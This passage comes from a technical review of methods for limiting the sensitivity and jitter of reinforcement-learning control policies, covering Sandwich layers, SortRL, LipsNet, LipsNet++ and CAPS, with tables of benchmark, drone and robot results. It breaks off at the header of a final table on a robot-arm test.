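Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, keep ordinary activations but limit them together with the weights on either side. Their Sandwich layer turns an input h into

g(h) = √2 · Aᵀ · Ψ · φ(√2 · Ψ⁻¹ · B · h + b), where A·Aᵀ + B·Bᵀ = I

Here φ is the activation function and Ψ a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. A version of the Cayley transform produces A and B from freely trained matrices. The Lipschitz constant of the layer is at most 1, for the following reason:

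1. When the input changes by δ, the activation multiplies each component of the change by a factor between 0 and 1. Let S be the diagonal matrix of these factors. Ψ and Ψ⁻¹ cancel, and the output changes by 2·Aᵀu, where u = S·B·δ.
2. Since A·Aᵀ = I − B·Bᵀ, the squared length of this change is 4‖u‖² − 4‖Bᵀu‖².
3. Because the factors in S lie between 0 and 1, ‖u‖² is at most u·(Bδ), which equals (Bᵀu)·δ.
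4. The squared length is therefore at most 4(Bᵀu)·δ − 4‖Bᵀu‖². This equals ‖δ‖² − ‖δ − 2Bᵀu‖², which never exceeds ‖δ‖².

Step 3 uses the fact that activation slopes are never negative, which the product bound does not use. For example, if Ψ = I, B has the entries 1/√2 and −1/√2, and all four entries of A are ½, then a final linear layer with weights (1/√2, 1/√2) makes the output exactly |x|, with a guaranteed limit of 1. Written as an ordinary network, this has the same weights as before, and the product of their norms is 2. Wang and Manchester found that the product of the norms was 65.9 in one trained network with a guaranteed limit of 1.

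Sandwich networks can also provably represent every network that satisfies a much tighter bound, which normally requires solving a semidefinite program, a large optimisation problem. This includes every linear layer with a norm of at most 1. They cannot represent networks whose true Lipschitz constant is within the limit but for which even this tighter bound exceeds it.

### Setting the overall limit

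A limit of 1 rarely suits the task. A designer can set the limit to γ by multiplying both the network's input and its output by √γ, or by multiplying only the last layer by γ. With γ = 4, a change of 0.01 in the observation moves the action by at most 0.04.

The right γ depends on the units of the observations. If an angle reaches the network in degrees instead of radians, the same γ lets the network's output change about 57 times as much for the same rotation. Designers therefore have to choose γ together with the scaling of the observations.

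The type of layer affects how much of the permitted sensitivity a network can use. Wang and Manchester trained networks to fit a square wave, where the steepest slope allowed gives the best fit at the jumps. With the limit γ set to 10, Sandwich networks reached 94.0% of it, orthogonal networks 64.5% and almost-orthogonal networks 47.9%.

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* compares all four layer types on the video game Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. The policy takes images as input and selects from a few paddle movements, so the task is not continuous control, but the test shows how the layers affect learning. The measured Lipschitz constants come from a search and may be lower than the true values.

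| Layer | Measured constant, γ = 10 | Score, γ = 10 | Measured constant, γ = 100 | Score, γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 2.78 | −19.4 | 42.4 | 14.8 |
| Almost-orthogonal | 2.95 | −16.9 | 17.4 | 8.9 |
| Cayley | 8.99 | 17.8 | 47.0 | 20.4 |
| Sandwich | 6.90 | 19.5 | 42.5 | 20.2 |

An unconstrained network scored 20.1 with a measured constant of 738. With γ = 20, spectral normalisation produced policies with a measured constant of 6.05 and a score of −18.7, while Sandwich policies of similar sensitivity almost always won. The game therefore does not need a steep policy, and low sensitivity alone does not explain the failures. The cause must lie in the policies the layers can express or in how fast they learn, and training with spectral normalisation and almost-orthogonal layers was very slow.

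The advantage of Sandwich layers varies with the task. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses such layers in networks that help prove a controlled machine will stay within a safe region of states. On an inverted pendulum, the proven region covered 74% of all states with Sandwich layers, 61% with orthogonal layers and 60% with spectral normalisation. On a cart-and-pole system, it covered 5.3% to 5.4% with all three.

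### When every reading can be wrong

All these limits measure a change in the observation by its Euclidean length. This suits an adversary who can spread a limited total change across the sensors. If every reading can be wrong by up to ε, the natural measure is the largest change in any single reading, called the l∞ norm.

A Euclidean limit on sensitivity gives a weaker guarantee against errors in individual readings as the number of readings grows. For example, a policy that adds up 49 readings and divides the sum by 7 has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1. If every reading shifts by 0.01 in the same direction, the action shifts by 0.07, seven times the error in any one reading. With n readings, each off by at most ε, a Euclidean limit of γ allows the action to shift by up to γ·√n·ε. For an image of 10,000 pixels, √n is 100, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

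SortRL, by Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, limits sensitivity in the l∞ norm directly. It contains no trained weight matrices. Each unit k in a layer receives the vector x from the previous layer and computes

yₖ = Σᵢ wᵢ · (i-th largest entry of |x + bₖ|), where wᵢ = (1 − ρ)·ρ^(i−1)

Training adjusts only the biases bₖ. The designer sets ρ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. With ρ = 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on.

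If each entry of the input x changes by at most ε, the output yₖ also changes by at most ε. Adding a bias leaves differences unchanged, and taking absolute values cannot enlarge them. After sorting, the i-th largest entry has still changed by at most ε. The weights are positive and add up to at most 1, so the weighted sum also changes by at most ε. Stacking such layers preserves this limit.

The sorting makes up for a weakness of ordinary layers. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), which introduced this type of network, proves that standard Lipschitz networks cannot achieve certain kinds of l∞ robustness or approximate certain Lipschitz functions.

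SortRL scores each action in a list and takes the one with the highest score. A perturbation of size ε can lower the best score by at most ε and raise the runner-up by at most ε, so it cannot change the choice if ε is less than half the gap between the two scores. For example, if the gap is 0.2, errors below 0.1 in each reading cannot change the action.

Nie and colleagues first train an ordinary policy on the task and record its choices in 50,000 to 100,000 states. They then train the SortRL network to imitate these choices and to widen the gap between the two best scores. They do not train the network by trial and error because its units' outputs are never negative, so the outputs build up from layer to layer unless training subtracts their average, and that average keeps shifting while a policy is still exploring.

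The guarantee based on score gaps does not apply to continuous commands, where even a small change in output changes the action. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) covers this case for policies that imitate demonstrations. The method limits the largest absolute row sum of each weight matrix, which is the l∞ counterpart of the spectral norm.

### Spectral normalisation on a humanoid

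Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, replaced LCP's gradient penalty with spectral normalisation on TOCABI, a 1.8 m, 100 kg humanoid. They normalised every layer of the actor and multiplied the last by a constant that sets γ. The policy sends torque commands to twelve leg joints 250 times a second.

Their main aim was to save memory. LCP used 18.98 GB of GPU memory, while spectral normalisation used 12.08 GB, about as much as training without smoothing. They used the freed memory to simulate 8,192 robots at once instead of 4,096, which raised the reward reached after a given number of updates. They report an average training time of four to five hours but do not compare the methods' training speeds.

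In simulation, LCP and spectral normalisation were about equally smooth. The average change in torque between steps was 9.8 with LCP and 9.3 with spectral normalisation, compared with 18.3 with smoothness rewards and 27.4 without smoothing. The error in following the commanded speed hardly differed.

The torque change depended heavily on γ. It was 9.3 at γ = 0.2 but 21.3 at γ = 1, little better than without smoothing. At γ = 0.1, the policy failed to learn.

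On the real robot, the unsmoothed policy vibrated and could not walk. The others completed three five-second tests:

| Command | Torque change, rewards | Torque change, LCP | Torque change, spectral norm. | Speed error, rewards | Speed error, LCP | Speed error, spectral norm. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 13.7 | 16.3 | 7.4 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| Turn | 10.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
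| Both | 12.3 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.055 |

Spectral normalisation gave the smoothest torques in two of the three tests but followed the commands least accurately in all three. The robot's joints also moved 22 to 40% more slowly than with LCP, so some of the smoothness may come from moving less. In the combined test, a robot standing still would have had an error of 0.050, slightly less than the walking robot's 0.055. The error includes the body's sway during each step, so the robot may still have moved roughly as commanded.

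### What a hard limit excludes

If commands range from −1 to 1 and the policy's slope is at most γ, the policy can go from full reverse to full forward only between states at least 2/γ apart. With γ = 4 this distance is 0.5, and with γ = 0.5 it is 4, which may be more than the whole range of the observations.

Swinging up a pendulum requires fairly abrupt reversals. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, a Sandwich policy with a Lipschitz bound of γ = 4 earned a return of −157, almost the same as the −153 of an unconstrained policy. With γ = 3, performance fell. A hard limit applies in every state, whereas a penalty would let the policy stay steep in the few states where this improves the return.

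The same limit γ also applies in every state. If the task requires a slope of 4 in one state, γ must be at least 4 everywhere, even in states where a slope of 0.5 would be enough and a steeper one would only amplify sensor noise.

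## LipsNet: a network with a learned, state-dependent limit

LipsNet, a policy network that Song and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the fixed limit γ with one learned during training. This limit can vary with the state, so the policy could react sharply while swinging a pendulum up and gently while balancing it.

### How LipsNet computes an action

LipsNet contains an ordinary network f and divides its output by its own sensitivity:

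π(s) = K(s) · f(s) / (‖J_f(s)‖ + ε)

Here J_f(s) is the Jacobian of f, ‖·‖ is the spectral norm, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. K(s) is a positive number meant as the policy's Lipschitz constant around the state s. K is a single trained number in the global version of LipsNet, while in the local version a second, smaller network computes it from the observation. Christmann and colleagues tested the local version because it performed best, and gave this second network one hidden layer of 32 units.

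The division makes it possible to control sensitivity through K. If the policy were K·f, training could halve K and double f without changing the policy. With the division, doubling f also doubles its Jacobian, so the two changes cancel.

For a policy with a single command, |f|/‖J_f‖ is roughly the distance from the current state to the nearest state where the command would be zero. The command's size is K times that ratio, so K affects how large the commands are as well as how steeply they change.

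Training adds a penalty on K, weighted by λ, to the policy's loss. The usual objective raises K where sharper reactions earn more reward, and the penalty lowers it elsewhere. The designer chooses λ instead of the limit itself. Christmann and colleagues used 0.1 on standard benchmark tasks and 0.00001 for a simulated hand that turns a cube.

The starting value of K matters too. In the experiments for *POISE*, a starting value of 50 pushed the commands to the ends of their range, so the final tests used 1 instead.

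Christmann and colleagues also found that the released code differed from the paper. In the paper, the network that computes K ends in a softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive. The code had a linear output, which can be negative. A negative K would reverse the sign of the command and make no sense as a limit. The LipsNet team confirmed that their experiments had used softplus and have since corrected the code.

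### Does K limit the sensitivity?

Differentiating the formula shows what K controls. With n(s) = ‖J_f(s)‖ + ε, the Jacobian of the whole policy is

J_π = K·J_f/n + f·(∇K)ᵀ/n − K·f·(∇n)ᵀ/n²

The norm of the first term is always below K. The second term appears when K varies with the state, and the third when the sensitivity of f varies. If the second and third terms are both zero, K is a valid limit.

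Suppose first that K is constant and f uses ReLU or another piecewise-linear activation. The network then divides its inputs into regions and is linear within each. Inside a region, n is constant and the policy's slope stays below K, but n can jump at the border between two regions. Take K = 1 and a function f that rises with slope 1 until s = 1 and with slope 3 after that. Ignoring ε, the policy's command rises to 1 as s approaches 1, then drops to 1/3 just past it. The command has slope 1 on both sides, but even the smallest step across the border changes it by 2/3. A policy with such a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant, and a machine whose state hovers near the border would jitter.

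Flat regions cause another problem. Where f is constant and nonzero, its Jacobian is zero, so the formula divides by ε alone. With ε = 0.0001, the value Christmann and colleagues used, the output is 10,000·K·f.

Smooth activations remove the jumps but make the third term nonzero almost everywhere. For example, f = tanh(s) has a slope of at most 1. With K = 1 and ε ignored, LipsNet turns it into sinh(2s)/2, whose slope, cosh(2s), is 1 at s = 0, 3.8 at s = 1 and 27 at s = 2. The division makes the policy steepest where f levels off. Training can therefore lower K and the penalty while the policy remains steep.

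In the local version, K varies with the state s, so the slope of K·f has a second term, f times the slope of K. Suppose f = s and K rises linearly from 1 to 2 as s goes from 1 to 1.2. At s = 1.1, K is 1.5, but the slope of K·s is 1.5 + 5·1.1 = 7.

Song and colleagues state that the normalisation makes LipsNet Lipschitz continuous, but the calculation supports this only within each linear region and when K is constant. *GraN-GAN* (Bhaskara, Aumentado-Armstrong and colleagues, 2022) claims only that a similar normalisation, used in image generation, guarantees a piecewise limit for networks with piecewise-linear activations.

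A small Jacobian in every region extends the limit to the whole network only if the network's output has no jumps. *Stochastic Sample Approximations* (2025) cites a theorem that a function's Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of its generalised Jacobian, which also covers kinks. The theorem assumes that the function is already Lipschitz, which rules out jumps.

The independent tests of LipsNet did not meet the conditions for the regional limit either. Christmann and colleagues used ELU, a smoothed form of ReLU, in f, and the *POISE* experiments used SiLU, which is also smooth. K is therefore better understood as a trainable control on sensitivity than as a guarantee like the one a Sandwich layer provides.

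### The cost of a Jacobian at every step

LipsNet must compute the Jacobian of f for every command, even after training. If this takes one backward pass per action component, each command for a robot with twelve joints requires about thirteen times as much computation as a plain network.

This is fast enough for small networks on a modern processor. A network with 50 inputs, hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, and twelve outputs has about 160,000 weights, so a LipsNet built on it needs roughly two million multiplications per command. A small microcontroller might be too slow to do that several hundred times per second. Training is also slower because, like LCP, it needs second derivatives.

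Kwak and Hwang point out that methods which only add a term to the loss avoid this run-time cost.

### LipsNet with noisy sensors

Song and colleagues report that LipsNet withstands noise well and produces significantly smoother actions than an ordinary network. They measure smoothness by the action fluctuation ratio, the average distance between consecutive actions.

*ODE-based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network called SmODE and compares it in detail with LipsNet as a baseline. The paper shares several authors with the LipsNet paper. In one test, a simulated car had to follow a double lane change while Gaussian noise disturbed its observations. The comparison also included model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the car to plan ahead at every step.

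| Noise | Fluctuation, plain network | Fluctuation, LipsNet | Fluctuation, SmODE | Fluctuation, MPC | Return, plain network | Return, LipsNet | Return, SmODE | Return, MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.312 | 0.069 | 0.061 | 0.238 | −1.11 | −0.89 | −0.78 | −0.82 |
| 0.10 | 0.645 | 0.125 | 0.110 | 0.439 | −1.73 | −0.93 | −0.84 | −1.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.842 | 0.169 | 0.137 | 0.554 | −2.27 | −0.99 | −0.88 | −1.51 |
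| 0.20 | 0.964 | 0.221 | 0.176 | 0.706 | −3.09 | −1.11 | −0.93 | −2.25 |

LipsNet reduced the fluctuation by 77 to 81% compared with the plain network. At the highest noise level, it earned the same return as the plain network did at the lowest. Wang and colleagues describe the noise levels as standard deviations in one place and as variances in another, so the strength of the noise is uncertain.

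Fluctuation still grew with the noise under LipsNet, rising by a factor of 3.2 between the lowest and highest noise levels, compared with 3.1 for the plain network. This is expected from a less sensitive policy, which responds less to both noise and real movement.

Wang and colleagues argue that under heavy noise, limiting the Lipschitz constant is not enough. Each neuron in SmODE therefore has a memory and moves gradually towards a target value, at a rate that depends on its inputs. A slow rate filters out fast changes. SmODE's fluctuation was 12% lower than LipsNet's at the lowest noise level and 20% lower at the highest, but SmODE takes two to three times as long to train as a plain network.

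Wang and colleagues also compared the networks on eight simulated tasks with DSAC, a variant of SAC whose critic predicts the whole distribution of returns. They tested two noise levels, with the variance adapted to each task. These are the results at the higher level:

| Task | Fluctuation, plain network | Fluctuation, LipsNet | Return, plain network | Return, LipsNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 0.68 | 0.50 | 9,335 | 9,338 |
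| Reacher | 0.44 | 0.39 | −10.5 | −9.8 |
| Humanoid | 0.69 | 0.62 | 10,567 | 10,715 |
| Pusher | 2.60 | 2.03 | −71 | −55 |
| Hopper | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1,108 | 1,787 |
| Walker | 1.80 | 1.45 | 1,597 | 4,981 |
| Ant | 2.30 | 2.10 | 197 | 1,532 |
| Car racing | 1.05 | 1.00 | 751 | 821 |

LipsNet was smoother on every task, but only by 5 to 26%, far less than on the lane change. A likely reason is that a car needs only slow steering, so most of the fluctuation in its commands comes from noise, whereas a walking robot has to change its commands quickly even with perfect sensors.

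LipsNet sometimes improved return much more than smoothness. On Walker, raising the noise from the lower to the higher level reduced the plain network's return by 72% and LipsNet's by 17%, although their fluctuation differed by only 19%. At the lower level, LipsNet's return was slightly below the plain network's on Reacher and Humanoid, and the two were equal on the double pendulum.

### LipsNet++ separates noise from steepness

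In *LipsNet++*, Song and colleagues treat sensor noise and a steep policy as separate causes of jitter. The observation is the true state plus noise, so by the chain rule the command can change no faster than the policy's sensitivity multiplied by the combined rate of change of the state and the noise.

Suppose the sensitivity is 5, the state moves by 0.01 per step and the noise changes by 0.05. The command can then change by up to 5·0.06 = 0.3 per step. Halving the sensitivity lowers this limit to 0.15 but also halves the response to real movement. Filtering the noise change to a fifth of its size lowers the limit to 0.1 and preserves the response to real movement, if the filter can separate noise from movement.

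LipsNet++ therefore has two parts, a filter and a controller, which train together. The filter works as follows:

1. Collect the most recent observations, for example the last five.
2. Apply a Fourier transform, which splits them into slow and fast components.
3. Multiply each component by an entry of a trained matrix H. An entry near 1 keeps the component, and an entry near 0 removes it.
4. Transform the result back into a cleaned observation and pass it to the controller.

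A penalty on H pushes its entries towards zero, so the filter keeps only the components that help the policy earn reward.

Noise might make one sensor's last four readings 1.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8 when the true value is 1. The Fourier transform separates these readings into a constant part of 1 and an alternating part of ±0.2. If H keeps the constant part and multiplies the alternating part by 0.25, the cleaned readings are 1.05, 0.95, 1.05 and 0.95.

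Every step of the filter is linear, so the cleaned observation is a weighted sum of recent readings, with learned weights. The filter can therefore cause delay, like the fixed output filters described earlier. If the last four readings are 0, 1, 2 and 3 and H keeps only the constant part, the controller receives 1.5 instead of the latest reading, 3. But the controller trains with the filter in place, so it can learn to allow for the delay. The window length also limits which frequencies the filter can separate. At 100 readings per second, a window of five separates only 0, 20 and 40 Hz.

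The controller is an ordinary network with a penalty on the norm of its Jacobian. The penalty replaces LipsNet's division, so the finished policy does not have to compute a Jacobian, and the network can use any differentiable activation. It also closes the loophole in LipsNet, because training penalises the controller's actual steepness instead of K. *FlipNet* (2025), an anonymous paper on an almost identical network, reports a proof that the Jacobian norm approximates the Lipschitz constant. However, as with LCP, the penalty does not set a firm limit on the policy's steepness.

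*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) measured how much a similar penalty slows the training of simulated characters that perform movements such as walking and backflips. Each training iteration took about 1.5 times as long, and training needed almost twice as many iterations, so the total time roughly tripled.

### Tests of LipsNet++

One of the simulated tests used a double integrator, a mass that the policy positions by accelerating it. When observations were noisy, LipsNet++ produced commands that fluctuated less than a plain network's. Its trained filter mainly kept the frequencies that contained the real signal.

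Song and colleagues also tested LipsNet++ on a small real vehicle that had to follow a path and avoid an obstacle. As they added more artificial noise to the vehicle's sensor readings, the plain network's return fell sharply, while LipsNet++'s return stayed high. In one test with strong noise, the vehicle crashed when the plain network controlled it but completed the task with LipsNet++.

*POISE* reports an independent test with less favourable results. The test replaced the actor in TD3 with LipsNet or LipsNet++, trained five policies for each task, and added no sensor noise. Lower Sm means smoother commands.

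| Task | Sm, plain TD3 | Sm, LipsNet | Sm, LipsNet++ | Return, plain TD3 | Return, LipsNet | Return, LipsNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 1.580 | 0.427 | 1.072 | 214 | 220 | 144 |
| Pendulum | 1.900 | 0.871 | 2.242 | −154.5 | −156.5 | −154.2 |
| Reacher | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.049 | −3.36 | −3.35 | −3.38 |
| Hopper | 2.645 | 2.153 | 2.625 | 3,595 | 3,170 | 3,475 |
| Walker | 1.818 | 1.562 | 1.514 | 4,596 | 5,167 | 5,142 |
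| Ant | 2.158 | 1.831 | 2.096 | 4,856 | 4,661 | 4,814 |

LipsNet reduced Sm by 73% on LunarLander and 54% on Pendulum, but by less than 20% on the three walking and hopping tasks. It was about as effective as CAPS, and each method was smoother on three tasks. LipsNet++ barely changed Sm on Reacher, Hopper and Ant, and its commands were rougher than plain TD3's on Pendulum. Its results on LunarLander and Pendulum varied widely between training runs.

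The test had no sensor noise for the LipsNet++ filter to remove, so the results mainly concern the controller. The controller's Jacobian penalty had only two candidate weights, 0.01 and 0.001, and a wider search might have found a better one.

Much of the remaining jitter came from the critic. Adding the critic penalty of *POISE* to LipsNet lowered Sm by a factor of up to 4.3, but the combination was hardly smoother than *POISE* with a plain actor. On Hopper, Sm was 0.503 with both and 0.561 with *POISE* alone. Combining *POISE* with LipsNet++ helped more. On Walker, it lowered Sm from 0.358 with *POISE* alone to 0.281, but it also lowered the return from 4,503 to 3,669.

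Song and colleagues claim that both networks are robust to noise, but they don't claim robustness to an adversary, and the tests described here used random noise. An adversary could get past the filter in LipsNet++, as it could an output filter, by shifting a sensor reading by a constant amount.

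## Energy use, jitter and simulation-to-reality transfer on real robots

Tests on real robots can reveal effects that most simulators leave out, such as motor current and heating. They also show whether a smooth policy still works when the robot differs from its simulated model.

### Drone flights with CAPS

Mysore and colleagues report that CAPS cut power consumption by almost 80% on the NF1, a custom-built racing drone with four propellers. A pilot commands how fast the drone should rotate about each of its three axes, and the controller turns these commands into motor signals. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper on the same drone, describes a policy network that takes up 12 KB and issues about 730 commands per second on the onboard processor.

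Mysore and colleagues trained ten CAPS agents with PPO from different random starting points, and all ten were safe to fly. They compared them with several other controllers:

- A PID controller, a conventional design that responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.
- The best agent from Neuroflight, an earlier project that trained PPO policies for the NF1 with a reward designed for smooth control. Only one of its dozens of agents had proved controllable on the real drone.
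- PPO agents with only the temporal or only the spatial term of CAPS.

The table gives the average error in following the commanded rotation, the average current, and the smoothness score Sm in thousandths. Lower is better in every column.

| Controller | Error, simulation (deg/s) | Error, flight (deg/s) | Current, flight (A) | Sm, simulation | Sm, flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 11.41 | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
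| Neuroflight | 7.30 | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.30 |
| Temporal term only | 11.36 | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 16.66 | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| CAPS | 9.26 | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |

The CAPS agents drew 79% less current than the Neuroflight agent and 40% less than the PID controller. They followed the pilot less accurately, with an error of 9.28 degrees per second against 5.19 for Neuroflight, but Mysore and colleagues consider the larger error acceptable for flight. The CAPS agents probably saved a little less power than current, because power is current times voltage and a battery's voltage drops under heavy load.

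### How much of the saving comes from CAPS

The Neuroflight agent is a weak baseline. Its motors overheated, which limited it to short test flights, and the 22.87 A figure for its current comes from a single agent. It also trained with a different reward, a sum of five terms with weights from 1 to a billion, including a penalty on changes in motor output. The CAPS agents trained with a simpler reward for accurate tracking and a minimum thrust. Mysore and colleagues did not fly an agent trained with the simpler reward and no smoothing, so the comparison with Neuroflight cannot separate the effect of CAPS from that of the new reward.

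The agents with only one CAPS term give a cleaner comparison. Adding the spatial term to the temporal one reduced the current by 36%, from 7.59 to 4.86 A. Adding the temporal term to the spatial one left the current about the same but reduced the error from 14.85 to 9.28 degrees per second. The spatial term therefore seems to account for the lower current, while the temporal term makes the drone follow the pilot more accurately.

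Some of the saving may come from manoeuvring less, since a controller that responds weakly to the pilot can save energy even if its commands are no smoother. In flight, the agents with only the spatial term were about as smooth as the PID controller (Sm of 0.37 against 0.40), but they drew 43% less current and had three times the tracking error.

*How to Train your Quadrotor* shows that most of the saving over Neuroflight is possible without CAPS. It uses PPO on the same drone but changes three parts of the training:

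- The reward is the geometric mean of three scores, for accuracy, small changes in motor output and moderate thrust. With scores of 1, 1 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.7 but the geometric mean is only 0.46, so an agent gains little by neglecting one goal.
- The policy observes the drone's rotation rate and its own previous command, as well as the error.
- The training commands vary continuously, as a pilot's do, instead of jumping to a fixed value and staying there.

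These agents drew 5.86 A, 74% less than the Neuroflight agent, and their error was only 4.20 degrees per second. The CAPS agents drew 17% less current than these agents, a difference well within the variation between agents, and had more than twice the error. The CAPS agents' reduction of almost 80% relative to the Neuroflight agent is therefore mostly due to that agent's high current draw, and is not evidence that a loss penalty saves more energy than a well-designed smoothness reward.

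### From simulation to flight

The CAPS agents had almost the same tracking error in simulation and in flight, 9.26 and 9.28 degrees per second. Mysore and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage because it lets a designer predict flight performance. But every other controller had a lower error in flight than in simulation, by between 11% and 56%. The real flights may have been easier than the simulated test, in which case CAPS was the only method that did not benefit. The PID controller's error fell partly because it was tuned separately for the simulator and the drone.

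Smoothness transferred less well. From simulation to flight, Sm rose by a factor of about 8 with CAPS, 18 with only the spatial term and 20 with only the temporal term. It rose by less than half for the PID controller and the Neuroflight agent, although the Neuroflight agent was still by far the roughest. A smoothness score from simulation can therefore greatly understate the jitter on hardware, even when the methods rank in roughly the same order.

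The spatial term alone also pushed the motor signals into distinct bands, with jumps between them. This may be because CAPS penalises the distance between actions rather than the squared distance. A sudden step in the policy therefore receives about the same average penalty as a gradual slope of the same height, whereas a squared penalty would be larger for the step.

Further training on the real machine can remove some of the jitter. In *Sim-Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation* (2023), fifteen steps of live adaptation reduced a drone's average current from 13.7 to 7.24 A and its Sm from 1.26 × 10⁻³ to 0.59 × 10⁻³. The average tracking error rose slightly, from 12.6 to 14.1. Because these results compare the same agents before and after adaptation, they are better evidence of a link between smoothness and energy use than the comparison of CAPS with Neuroflight, although adaptation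 may have changed more than smoothness.

### An independent benchmark

Christmann and colleagues compared seven smoothing methods with plain PPO on eight simulated tasks, training nine policies for each combination of method and task. Four tasks were standard benchmarks, and one used the cube-turning hand. The other three used a four-legged robot that had to imitate a recorded gait, walk at a commanded velocity, or stand on its hind legs.

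Five of the methods already existed: CAPS, L2C2, LipsNet, spectral normalisation of the output layer only, and Liu-Lipschitz. Liu-Lipschitz, which comes from work on modelling three-dimensional shapes, gives each layer a trainable limit on its weights and penalises the product of the limits.

The remaining two methods are hybrids that use a LipsNet network and add either the CAPS or the L2C2 penalty to the training loss. The combination makes sense because LipsNet's trained value K does not reliably limit the policy's sensitivity, while the added penalty acts on differences between the policy's actual outputs.

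Christmann and colleagues recommend the hybrid of LipsNet and L2C2. They report that it was 26.8% smoother than plain PPO on average and that its return was at most 2.8% lower. The table shows the underlying results. Higher return is better, and lower Sm means smoother actions.

| Task | Return, plain PPO | Return, hybrid | Sm, plain PPO | Sm, hybrid | Change in Sm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −944 | −870 | 0.77 | 0.64 | −17% |
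| Reacher | −6.05 | −6.27 | 0.062 | 0.035 | −44% |
| Hand turning a cube | 5,025 | 4,913 | 1.82 | 1.57 | −14% |
| Quadruped, imitation | 697 | 678 | 0.68 | 0.52 | −24% |
| Quadruped, velocity | 5.98 | 5.83 | 0.40 | 0.26 | −35% |
| Quadruped, handstand | 3.37 | 3.45 | 0.64 | 0.46 | −28% |
| Ant | 833 | 1,684 | 1.94 | 0.87 | −55% |
| Lunar Lander | 170 | −281 | 0.624 | 0.095 | −85% |

The 26.8% average improvement in smoothness covers only the first six tasks. Christmann and colleagues left out Ant and Lunar Lander because results there varied widely between methods. Including them would raise the average to 38%, but the claim about return would no longer hold. On Lunar Lander, the hybrid produced very smooth commands but failed at the task. Even among the six tasks, the return on Reacher fell by 3.6%, more than the stated maximum, although this difference is small compared with the variation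 between training runs.

The hybrid did better than either of its parts. Over the same six tasks, L2C2 alone was about 5% smoother than plain PPO, and LipsNet alone was about 9% rougher, mainly because of poor results on Reacher and Pendulum. The L2C2 figure may be too low, because its published score and the spread between runs are identical for the velocity and imitation tasks, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

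The hybrid of LipsNet and CAPS was slightly smoother, at 28.4% over the six tasks, but it lost 22% of the return on the hand and scored −304 on Lunar Lander. CAPS alone and spectral normalisation also had negative returns on Lunar Lander. Christmann and colleagues suspect that policies there get stuck optimising smoothness before they learn the task, and a better schedule for the penalty might help. The later success of CATS, whose penalty starts at zero, supports this idea.

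Spectral normalisation failed most clearly on the hand, where the policy stopped doing the task. Christmann and colleagues had fixed the norm of the output layer at 1 for every task, without tuning it. The failure therefore shows the danger of using one limit everywhere. It doesn't show that spectral normalisation can't work on complex robots, since Shin and colleagues tuned the limit and used the method successfully on a humanoid.

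### Domain randomisation also smooths

Christmann and colleagues then ran the three quadruped tasks on a real robot. They trained these policies with domain randomisation, which varies conditions in simulation so that the policy can cope with differences between the simulator and the robot. They varied the robot's mass by up to 5%, the stiffness of its joint controllers by up to 10% and the ground friction between 0.1 and 1.5. They also added noise to the actions and to the readings of orientation, velocity, joint angles and foot contact.

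As a control, they trained plain PPO without randomisation and ran it on two of the tasks. They did not run it on the handstand because the policy's large oscillations might have damaged the robot. Randomisation made plain PPO significantly smoother, although it is usually used to make the policy work on hardware.

Sensor noise probably accounts for much of this effect. A steep policy turns small sensor errors into large errors in its commands, so it earns less reward during training.

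The effect of sensor noise resembles a gradient penalty. Suppose that a small error in the action lowers the return by c times the squared error. If every reading has independent noise with standard deviation ν, the expected loss of return is about c·ν²·‖J‖_F², where ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm of the policy's Jacobian. LCP penalises the same norm, but with sensor noise the weight c depends on the task, so a steep policy loses more return where precise actions matter more.

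With randomisation, the smoothing methods had less room for improvement. All of them made the real robot's commands smoother on the velocity task, but on the imitation and handstand tasks several produced rougher commands than plain PPO with randomisation. L2C2 and its hybrid with LipsNet did best overall, and all methods achieved similar returns.

Christmann and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to randomisation, but their comparison can't prove it. Moving from simulation to hardware changed both the machine and the training, and they did not run the smoothing methods on the robot without randomisation. They also calculated the hardware scores from runs of only six seconds.

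One difference between policies appeared only when someone lifted the robot or flipped it over. The plain policies then often sent sudden bursts of rapidly oscillating commands, whereas with the hybrid of LipsNet and L2C2, the robot stopped moving until it was upright on the ground again. Christmann and colleagues observed this behaviour but did not measure how often it occurred.

### Transfer without randomisation

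Smoothing made a larger difference on the robot arm that jittered too much under plain PPO to hold its hand near a target. Ahn and colleagues trained its policies without randomisation or smoothness rewards. The arm had to keep its hand near a target for one second in the Reach task and place a cube on a table in the other. For each method and task, they chose the policy with the best success rate in simulation and tested it on the real arm, using 36 targets for Reach and 10 cube placements for the other task.

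| Method | Reach within 10 cm | Reach within 5 cm | Sm on Reach, simulation | Sm on Reach, real arm | Cube placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
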